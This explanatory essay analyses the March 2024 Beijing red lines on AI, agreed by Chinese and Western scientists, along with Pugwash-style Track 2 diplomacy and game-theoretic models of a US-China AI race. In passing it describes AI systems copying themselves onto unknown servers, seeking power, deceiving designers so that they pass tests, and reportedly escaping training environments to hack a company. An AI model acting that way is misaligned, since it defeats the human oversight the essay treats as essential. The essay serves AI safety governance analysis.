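# Loss-of-Control Red Lines as Common Ground Between American and Chinese AI Scientists

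## What loss of control, red lines and unofficial scientific talks are

On 10 and 11 March 2024, AI scientists and governance experts from China and the West met in Beijing and signed a short list of things no AI system should ever do, including copying itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto, Yoshua Bengio of Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The list binds no government, but it was unusual for its time because the United States had been restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and each government saw the other as its main competitor in AI.

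### Three descriptions of AI danger

People who warn about AI often have different dangers in mind. *Loss of control* is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily correct or stop it. For example, a company might decide to shut down an AI agent that has already put working copies of itself on servers the company doesn't know about. Nobody in this example intends harm. *Misuse* is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system, as when someone with little training in biology gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Here the danger comes from the system doing what its user asks.

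In an *adversary framing*, the threat is a rival state that has or uses powerful AI. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, reports that in September 2026 Donald Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. On the Chinese side, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a warning from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster that safety talks could turn into another attempt to contain the country's rise.

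A single event can fit all three descriptions. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese security experts worry about an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves the affected government minutes to decide whether the other side has attacked. The system might have acted on its own, or a criminal or the rival country might have directed it. Speakers also mix the descriptions. During his visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi Jinping called for preventing the misuse of AI and said that AI must stay under human control.

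### What a red line limits

A red line is a behaviour or capability that AI systems should never have, whatever the benefit. Limiting behaviour differs from limiting capability, much as a ban on firing a gun differs from a ban on owning one. A model that manages to copy itself in a sealed test has crossed a capability limit, even if it would never try to outside the test, but it stays within a behaviour limit as long as it doesn't copy itself outside.

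Testers can check a capability limit before release by asking the model to do the forbidden thing in a safe environment. But the skills involved are ordinary. A model that can write software and administer computers has much of what it needs to copy itself, so a strict capability limit rules out many useful systems, and a developer may cross it without having decided to. A behaviour limit restricts developers less, but a violation may come to light only after the system has done the forbidden thing, and perhaps after it has hidden it.

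The scientists have drawn red lines around both capabilities and actions. The organisers of the Beijing meeting summarise its list as a ban on developing systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. A year later, in Shanghai, they wrote of actions that AI must never take. Between those meetings, participants in Venice proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be getting close to a red line and its developer must give more rigorous proof of safety. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints much of the Venice text, which names "loss of human control or malicious use" as two routes to catastrophe.

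### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. Track 2 talks are unofficial discussions between people from the two sides who have no official mandate but may advise those who do. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial but include some officials. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* sets out the usual case for Track 2. Participants understand what worries their own government, can float ideas that an official could not, and can take the good ones home. They may also come to trust each other, which matters if the two governments later have to rely on each other's word. However, they cannot commit their governments to anything.

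Unofficial talks can also continue when official ones stop. Thorbecke writes that official US–China engagement on AI safety halted for two years before the two governments agreed in 2026 to resume it under the heading of "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice and Shanghai during the halt.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

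Those meetings belong to the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track 2 series. Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first at Ditchley Park near Oxford on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, now runs an AI institute at Tsinghua. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and then, in 2026, London. The London meeting was again about loss of control, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. At a typical meeting, participants talk in private for a day or two and sign a consensus statement, which they then take to officials.

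The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the dialogues. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page from the American research organisation FAR.AI, credits Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk with helping to develop the first dialogue and then founding the Forum. It began as a project inside FAR.AI, which announced the Forum's independence in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The Forum takes no money from companies' AI labs. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses* records a grant from Coefficient Giving, the American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The Forum has American origins and at least some American funding, but Chinese institutions have shared the hosting. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners for the 2025 meeting.

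Gardels puts his hope in "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside. That description is a little generous, since some signatories work for AI companies. The chief executive of the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, and a researcher from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, signed in Venice. The group is also not purely American and Chinese, since Hinton and Bengio, its most famous Western members, both work in Canada.

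The Chinese signatories have close ties to the state. Fu Ying, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, is a former vice foreign minister. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who signed in Beijing and Venice, chairs the expert committee on AI governance that China's science ministry set up in 2019. Yao and Zhang head institutes at a state university. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers. They met senior officials again after the Shanghai meeting. The organisers describe no such session with the American government at any of the first four meetings. These ties give the statements a route into Chinese policy, but they also make it hard to tell whether the Chinese signatories could have signed something Beijing disliked.

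### The precedent: Pugwash

The Beijing signatories compared their task with the scientific cooperation that helped the world avoid nuclear war. The main example is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) begins the story in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test went wrong and showered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists called on scientists everywhere to meet and discuss the danger. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries did so in July 1957, in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash. They came as individuals, argued in private and published their findings. The conferences still run, and they shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, their long-serving secretary general.

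The rule that participants came as individuals was only loosely followed. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) recount in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that communist governments sent official delegations, and that Beijing controlled its own in the interest of the state. They add that some American members kept in close touch with the White House, partly so that the other side would take them seriously, and that in the early 1960s the State Department barred some government advisers from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists.

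The best-studied case of Pugwash's influence concerns missile defence. American scientists argued that anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, were dangerous for two reasons. A rival would respond by building more warheads, since that was the cheapest way to overwhelm the defence. And in a crisis both sides would have a reason to strike first, because the attacker's defences might stop the weakened retaliation. According to British Pugwash (2025), the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet delegation, was still arguing for Soviet defences at a 1964 conference in Udaipur, India. After further informal meetings, he warmed to the American view later that year. Physics Today's *Arms control physics* credits him and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, with helping to persuade their government. In 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile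 Treaty limited each country to two defensive sites. In slides for Pugwash (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel says that American scientists convinced Soviet scientists, who convinced their leaders.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued for that chain in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, using Soviet archives. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, finds the argument powerful. Rani finds good evidence that Americans changed Soviet scientists' minds, but very thin evidence that those scientists then took the argument to the leadership in person, though Soviet secrecy would explain that. A bigger problem is that the leaders had other motives. They wanted an arms control success, and they may already have concluded that missile defence would never work, in which case they were giving up very little. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the scientists' argument was crucial and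 that the leaders would have signed regardless, but still counts the case as a big win for Track 2. Even odds seem weak support for that verdict, especially as Rani picked the case because it was a likely success.

The evidence that such talks influenced the test ban is weaker. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists came up with the idea of sealed "black boxes" that would record earth tremors to reveal secret tests, and British Pugwash says the meeting influenced the 1963 treaty. But seismic boxes detect underground explosions, which the treaty left legal, so any influence the meeting had on the treaty did not come from the black boxes.

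In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) claims "successes and partial successes" for the wider movement of scientists, doctors and peace activists, including restraints on nuclear testing and Soviet acceptance of on-site inspections. He says rough military parity, the cost of the arms race to the Soviet economy, and the respect for scientists that gave them privileged access to Soviet leaders all helped. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) argues that the scientists had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy in the 1980s but got less done after 1989, when a looser political system left them freer to speak.

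Evangelista is cautious about applying this to China, where power is also concentrated. He mostly asks questions, including whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to the leaders and whether the leaders could act on their advice against the security establishment. He also points out that Soviet and American scientists had few other ways to meet, whereas Chinese and American scientists have many, so a conference between them is less notable.

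The historian Benjamin Wilson has a harsher view of the American side. In a 2025 Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, he argues that the scientists who promoted arms control represented weapons contractors and other powerful institutions, always ended up asking for more weapons research, and spent great energy dismissing disarmament as utopian. If he is right, the scientists also took ideas from the state and lent it their prestige.

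### How to tell whether scientists moved a government

Historians find it hard to determine how much influence Pugwash had, partly because its meetings were private (Rubinson 2019, *Pugwash literature review*) and partly because many of the relevant papers remain classified. The missile defence case still suggests what evidence to look for in the AI dialogues, and how each kind can mislead.

If scientists persuaded officials, the officials should have taken up the idea after the scientists did, with no likelier source in between. The Soviet dates fit, with a change of mind in 1964 and a treaty in 1972, but American officials were making the same argument to Soviet leaders before and during the negotiations, so the dates alone don't show who persuaded whom.

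If a government document repeats something specific from a scientists' statement, coincidence becomes less plausible. A rule against AI systems copying themselves without human approval would be stronger evidence than the phrase "human control", which is too common to count for much. Even then, shared wording shows only that officials had encountered the idea, not that they believed it. The Soviet government came to defend limits on missile defence in strategic terms, but Rani suggests that it may have borrowed the Americans' language simply to make negotiation easier.

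Another test is whether the idea reached government through an identifiable person who sat with the scientists and whom officials listened to. Millionshchikov and Artsimovich played that role in Moscow, and Fu Ying and Xue Lan are the obvious candidates in Beijing. The American candidate is much less clear. Even a government that passes all these tests may have been about to act anyway. Kraft and colleagues also distinguish direct influence on policy from influence on the climate of opinion in which officials make it, and the tests will mostly miss the second kind.

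Participants' claims about the influence of their own talks need particular care. In 1972 Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with six arms control agreements, in a report meant to justify continued state support for his group. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice statement, Ya-Qin Zhang says that many governments, including China's, have drawn on IDAIS statements in making policy. He may well be right, but he convened the dialogues and names no document or official.

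## Why rivals might agree on loss of control when they disagree on misuse and on each other

Scientists from rival countries may have agreed to sign the Beijing list because an AI system that escapes human control harms the country that built it along with everyone else. So winning the race to build such a system would gain a country nothing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that no state gains when its rival loses control either. Each side therefore has a selfish reason to want the other's AI to be safe.

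Warnings about AI risks other than loss of control can make governments want the technology more. An official who hears that a model can break into a power company's network or help design a pathogen learns that it would make a useful weapon and that the other side may soon have one. The natural response is to get it first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI.

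Rivals' interests can conflict over loss of control too. A system that could overpower its makers would be very valuable to anyone who kept it under control, so a warning about loss of control also makes winning the race sound more valuable. Whether the warning discourages racing depends on how likely the listener thinks an escape is, and on how much worse it would be than losing to the rival.

### A worked example

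The following example and its numbers are invented for illustration. Two states each choose whether to race for very advanced AI or hold back. If one races alone and keeps control of the AI, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, they get 50 each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. But whenever anyone races, there is a probability *p* that the AI escapes control, and then both states get −100 instead.

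| What a state gets on average | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival holds back | 80 | 20 |
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 |
| Both race | 35 | −10 |
| It holds back and the rival races | −10 | −40 |

At *p* = 0.1, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 80 instead of 50 against a rival that holds back, and 35 instead of −10 against a rival that races. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 35, although both would get 50 if both held back.

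At *p* = 0.4, racing against a rival that holds back brings only 20, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back does better to hold back too. If it expects the rival to race, it should still race, because it gets −10 instead of −40. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one results depends on what the states expect of each other. The game changes from one type to the other at *p* = 0.25, where racing alone brings exactly 50.

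When *p* is above 0.25, fear of losing control makes mutual restraint possible, but the states still need to trust each other. A state that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back should hold back only if *p* is above 0.40. At *p* = 0.3, it would need to be about 78% sure that its rival will hold back.

Hostility further raises the threshold for holding back. Suppose that a rival's victory leaves the loser with −80 instead of 0. A state that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back should now hold back only if *p* is above about 0.48. The game still changes at 0.25, since a state that is sure its rival will hold back needn't worry about the rival winning. In this example, an adversary framing works against agreement because it makes losing look worse without making an escape look any likelier.

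The 0.25 also depends heavily on how bad an escape would be. If the loss were 900 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to *p* = 0.05. AI researchers tend to give fairly low probabilities to the very worst outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that typical median forecasts of human extinction from AI are around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Given those figures, someone who thinks an escape would be roughly as bad as losing a war should race, but someone who thinks it would end the human species probably shouldn't.

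### Published models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A working AI brings the winner 1, and a disaster brings everyone 0. When another team succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that team, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster for that team.

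Suppose that capability varies over the same range as safety and that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Two teams with an enmity of 1 both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If their enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

More surprisingly, if the two hostile teams learn how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader with a close competitor drops precautions to stay ahead. The teams in this model cannot agree to stop, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. Openness between the United States and China would have a different use if an agreement were available, so this result is not a general argument against it.

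Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue from the premises of people who want America to race. Those people usually assume that superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability at almost every mental task, would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that if this assumption is true, losing control would be both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's if it escaped. And unless the AI improved extremely fast, rivals would catch up or intervene before one country gained such a lead. Fast improvement would leave little time to work out how to control the AI. They also warn that racing could lead a rival to start a war to stop the project, and could end democracy in the winning country by giving a handful of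 people control of the AI.

They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In their payoffs, mutual restraint brings each state 10 and mutual racing 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. On these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, which fits their claim that checks on an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoffs chosen. In the example above, at *p* = 0.4, the required chance is one in two.

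Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a sensible government races anyway. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards either Chinese dominance or a Chinese loss of control as equally bad as losing control itself. It should go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%, even if it fully accepts that the project could end humanity. They propose that the two countries work together to lower the 20%.

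The 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues fixes the risk from racing at 15% and varies how bad a disaster would be. A state that pauses takes full precautions and moves more slowly, but it may still get there first. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest where small advantages matter a lot, the paper's formulas imply that both race if a disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. When one state is ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the other races to catch up.

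In the worked example, by contrast, a state never gains by holding back against a racer, because the racer's risk stays the same whatever the other state does. In the paper, one state's caution can help even when the other has none, since the careful state may win and end the danger. The paper's model is more favorable to unilateral restraint, but it seems plausible mainly for a state with a comfortable lead.

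Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would move the world towards a stable pause. Their evidence for this is weaker than their model. It consists of open letters, American opinion polls, the British summit of 2023, new government safety institutes and an executive order by Joe Biden that Donald Trump has since rescinded. Only the summit is evidence of what Chinese leaders think, because China signed its declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

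### Objections

The two governments may not agree on *p*. If, in the worked example, one state believes that *p* is 0.1 and the other that it is 0.4, the less worried state races whatever the other does. The more worried state can see this, so it races too, since −10 is better than −40. One sceptical government is therefore enough to cause a race that the other badly wants to avoid. Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs for future work, which is a large gap for a model of these two countries.

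It is also unclear whose belief counts as a country's. In September 2026, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted to slow frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Trump rejected that and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Events may bring opinions closer together, because officials in both countries now have a domestic example of a model acting outside its limits. The same article reports that OpenAI models broke out of their training environment that summer and hacked another company, and that a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot also acted outside the limits of its tests.

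Governments may also disagree about whether superintelligence is worth racing for. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build it, at least in public, and cite research that attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to people associated with the United States. If they are right, China may not expect to build superintelligence, and so would give up little by promising not to build an uncontrollable one. Its agreement would then be weaker evidence of shared fear than it seems. Rendall and colleagues add that China might start to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

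Each side may also think that it would control AI better than the other. Suppose a state in the example believes that its own AI would escape with probability 0.1 and the rival's with probability 0.4. If the rival races, the state now expects 20 from racing and −40 from holding back. If the rival holds back, it expects 80 from racing and 50 from holding back. It therefore races whatever the rival does, partly because it fears that the rival would lose control of its AI.

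Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in 2024. He wanted America to build a lead over China and then use some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan requires China to do nothing while it falls behind. They add that it requires an American government that would use the lead for safety, and they see little enthusiasm for that in the Trump administration. These are good objections to the plan, but people can still hold the belief behind it, and officials in Beijing could just as easily hold it about themselves.

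Calls for restraint can look like a trick, and sometimes they would be one. At *p* = 0.1, a state that intends to race gets 80 if its rival holds back and only 35 if its rival races too, so it has a strong reason to talk about the dangers of racing. A sincere state would use the same words, so its rival can't judge sincerity from the words alone. The problem is worse when one side is ahead, because a freeze preserves the leader's advantage and a delay gives the other side time to catch up. The Chinese account that warned of safety talks as containment had a counterpart in Washington, where the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said that a unilateral ban would hand China an enormous advantage.

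Actions that require a country to give something up are more convincing. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country share its solutions for keeping AI under control, as the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Inspections would be more convincing still, but monitoring that reveals enough to show a state is complying may also reveal things that make the state less secure. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this problem the main reason arms control is rare.

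Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an easier case than AI in general, because a project to build it would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They concede that this would change if developers could spread the training over many sites or do it with much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make widely available hardware sufficient, in which case an agreement that relies on counting data centres would work only for a limited time.

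The last objection is that some misuse is a shared danger too. Neither government wants a terrorist group to make a virus or a criminal gang to shut down hospitals. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (September 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University listed AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents as risks the two countries share, and chips, models and export controls as areas of competition. Joint texts list misuse alongside loss of control too. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects several, including the declaration from the 2023 British summit, which names both intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control". The scientists' Beijing list also covers weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

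This objection defeats the simple version of the argument. Rivals have reason to agree when a harm falls on both sides, as it can when a terrorist uses AI or nobody controls an AI, but not when a government uses AI to attack its rival. Misuse is therefore partly common ground and partly central to the rivalry, and both parts involve the same AI skills. A government would want its intelligence agency to have a model that finds weaknesses in software, but would not want criminals to have it. The remedies may also burden one country more than the other. Keeping dangerous models away from criminals could mean restricting models that anyone can download, and Zhou Bo, another Tsinghua researcher whom China Daily interviewed, praised China's emphasis on this kind of openness.

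### Research that rivals could share

If either side's loss of control would harm both, they should be able to work on some safety problems together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) begins with why rivals have cooperated on sensitive technology before. Sometimes neither side could manage a danger alone, and sometimes the leader gained by giving something away, as with the nuclear locks. The Open Skies Treaty made surprises less likely by letting countries photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft with agreed sensors. America and Russia also shared the cost of the International Space Station.

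Cooperation on AI safety can also backfire. The research may make AI more capable in general, help the rival more than oneself, or expose secrets. A partner may plant a hidden weakness in something the two sides build together. Bucknall and colleagues judged four areas of work against these risks and found verification methods and shared protocols easier than the other two.

Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. This teaches the checker little about how to build a better one. The main worries are that inspectors in a data centre would see more than they should, and that one side could build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. The paper suggests developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Protocols are written rules and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They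 mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to leak.

Shared infrastructure and joint testing of models are riskier. Computers and software for safety research can also serve other research. Testers need techniques for getting the best possible performance out of a model, and a rival could use those techniques to improve its own models. Testing whether a model can attack computer networks may also require sharing details of one's own defences.

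This is a problem for red lines, because finding out whether a model can copy itself requires testing it, and testing falls in the harder group. Rivals could more easily agree on what counts as crossing a line, and on how to confirm each other's reports, than examine each other's models. The ranking explicitly leaves out the benefits of cooperation. It orders the areas by how safe they are for the participants, which may not match how useful they are.

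*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that nations and companies should cooperate on some safety research "even when they believe themselves to be competitors", and compares this to Boeing and Airbus sharing information on aviation safety. The comparison probably makes cooperation between governments look more likely than it is, because Boeing and Airbus answer to regulators and don't prepare for war with each other.

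Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. They also report that in 2017 China became the most common foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign author.

### What American and Chinese documents have in common

If the argument is right, the two governments should worry about loss of control in similar ways. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) offer the most systematic test in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, draft laws, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. Bilingual researchers read them line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk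 or governance method they covered. The team then graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

Overlap was strong on unreliable systems and on users' inability to tell how a system reaches its results, both ordinary matters of product quality. Overlap was moderate on bias, systems that fail in unusual conditions, the difficulty of explaining what a model does, weak cybersecurity and "dangerous capabilities", the category that includes weapons and loss of control. It was weak on privacy.

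Within dangerous capabilities, the team found more common ground on misuse than on loss of control, which goes against the argument. Overlap was quite strong on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the Americans wrote about them more, and there was some overlap on cyberattacks. On AI systems that act on their own, copy themselves or evade human control, the team found only some evidence of Chinese concern and far more discussion in the United States.

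Some of the apparent agreement on weapons is limited. A Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft omitted them. A state-linked Chinese institute tested models for hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, whereas Biden's order focused on how much an AI would help someone build a weapon. Both countries worried about AI-written malware, but their interests also conflicted. Another American order restricted investment abroad for fear of strengthening the cyber capabilities of "countries of concern".

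The study also has limits that reduce its weight today. Nine documents from the American executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from the Biden order that Trump rescinded. The team resolved disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often its readers agreed. It left out international declarations, where governments say what they want foreigners to hear. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings, though the study found weak Chinese interest in loss of control, which is hardly the result the Forum would have wanted. The early date helps in judging the scientists' influence, because documents gathered a month after the Beijing meeting give a fair picture of official concern before the scientists' red lines could have had much effect.

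### What the cases should show

If rivals cooperate on loss of control because both would lose from it, people from both countries should sign texts about it more readily than texts about military or intelligence uses, even when relations are bad. Those texts should set the same terms for both sides. Agreement should become easier after incidents that make an escape look more likely, especially when each country has had one. Where governments refuse a deal, their main objection should be that they can't check on the other side, since trust is the problem that remains once both take the danger seriously. A government that feared losing control would not treat a pause by its rival as a chance to pull ahead.

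It would count against the argument if governments agreed on terrorism and crime at least as readily as on loss of control, as the documents of 2024 suggest they do. It would also count against it if they endorsed human control only in statements that commit them to nothing, and avoided the subject when someone proposed a limit on what they can build, or if each government always claimed that the other country's AI was the most likely to escape. Finally, the scientists might keep agreeing while their governments don't. In that case, they may agree because they share a profession and the organisers choose whom to invite, rather than because both countries would lose.

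## The Beijing statement of March 2024 and its five red lines

The scientists in Beijing agreed on red lines for both misuse and loss of control in the same document. If rivals find loss of control easier to agree on, the document's wording may show signs of it.

### From Ditchley Park to Beijing

The participants in the first dialogue, at Ditchley Park, had already signed a statement in October 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, lists nineteen signatories, four of them from Chinese institutions. The signatories thought AI might soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and saw a serious risk that future systems "may escape human control altogether". They recommended setting clear red lines and immediately shutting down any system that crossed one,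 along with all its copies, but didn't say what the lines should be.

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises people who organise such dialogues, drawing on research into comparable past events and on the literature about Track 2 talks. Heide was helping to set up IDAIS when the guide came out, on the same day as the Ditchley statement.

The list came out of the second dialogue, which the Safe AI Forum held with the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, at the Aman Summer Palace in Beijing. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants spent the first day comparing research agendas and possible regulations, and ended it with the consensus statement. The audience on the second day included officials and company heads, among them Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese model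 developer 01.AI. The IDAIS website names 24 signatories, of whom 13 are from China, 10 from Western countries and one from Singapore.

### The five lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has a short preamble followed by a sentence or two on each red line. The signatories said the list was not exhaustive and promised to add to it at later dialogues.

The replication line rules out any system that is able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers building a new AI that is about as capable or more so, which means a model can't avoid it by making a successor instead of a copy. If a thief steals a model and helps it spread to other computers, the rule isn't broken, because a human has approved and assisted the copying. The wording is otherwise strict because, taken literally, it limits what a system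 can do as well as what it does. It also sets no minimum for "improve", so a coding agent that repairs a fault in its own software has arguably improved itself.

The power-seeking line is the only one about conduct alone. Under it, no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The prohibition again applies to the system itself. The signatories didn't define power, and "unduly" is open to many readings. If an AI agent gives itself administrator rights on a server because it needs them to finish a job, it gains power. Whether that gain is undue presumably depends on what its operators would have allowed, although the signatories didn't write that. If so, a company or government could authorise its system to gain a great deal of influence without the system crossing the line.

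The weapons red line concerns harm that people do with an AI system's help. The signatories ruled out systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", along with violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions. How much help is substantial depends on who gets it and what else they could have used. A model that teaches a biology student a lot might teach an experienced virologist almost nothing, and the signatories didn't say whose ability counts or whether to compare the model with a search engine. "Actors" could also mean anyone. Read literally, the line would stop an American or Chinese nuclear weapons laboratory from using AI to design a better warhead, though the signatories probably didn't intend this.

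The cyberattack line is harder to classify. It rules out any system that could "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". "Autonomously" describes how the system carries out the attack, without specifying who wanted it. A system crosses the line whether it starts the attack on its own or a criminal chooses the target and types one instruction. A government's own cyber weapon also crosses it if it works unaided. A model that does most of the work for a hacker, who does the rest by hand, is probably permitted, even if the damage is the same. The statement gives no sum for "serious" losses, and "equivalent harm" could refer to a hospital losing power or to a leak of state secrets. Because the limit is again on ability, it would also cover a tool that a company uses only to find weak points by attacking its own network.

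The deception line says that no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four. It does not cover a chatbot that lies to its users about something else. A system could cross the line without intending to deceive anyone, since the wording concerns what people end up believing. "Consistently" is an odd threshold, because one successful deception in testing before release might be enough to get a dangerous model onto the market. This is also the hardest line to check, because a model that had crossed it would pass its tests unless the testers had some other way to find out what it could do.

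### Who the wrongdoer is, and who is missing

In the preamble, the signatories attribute catastrophic and perhaps existential risks to "misuse and loss of control", without ranking the two. A World Economic Forum page (2025) separates red lines on harmful uses by people from those on harmful autonomous behaviour, and cites the Beijing statement for a similar idea. Under that division, the lines on replication, power seeking and deception concern behaviour, the weapons line concerns use, and the cyberattack line concerns both. Most of the list is therefore about systems that people can't control, but all 24 signatories also accepted a line about human wrongdoing. If agreement had depended on uncontrollability, the weapons line should have been a problem, and none of the signatories' public comments suggest that it was.

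None of the red lines treats a government as the wrongdoer. The signatories name no country, army or intelligence service, and they don't mention chips, export controls or which side is ahead. Some of these omissions look deliberate, because signatories raised the missing subjects elsewhere. At Ditchley Park they had urged governments to "rein in reckless competition", but the Beijing text doesn't mention competition. A week after the Beijing meeting, Xue Lan called in an interview for a ban on military uses of AI, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter published by the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. That isn't in the text either. The discussions were private, so it is unclear whether anyone proposed such a line and met resistance, or whether no one tried because they expected it to fail.

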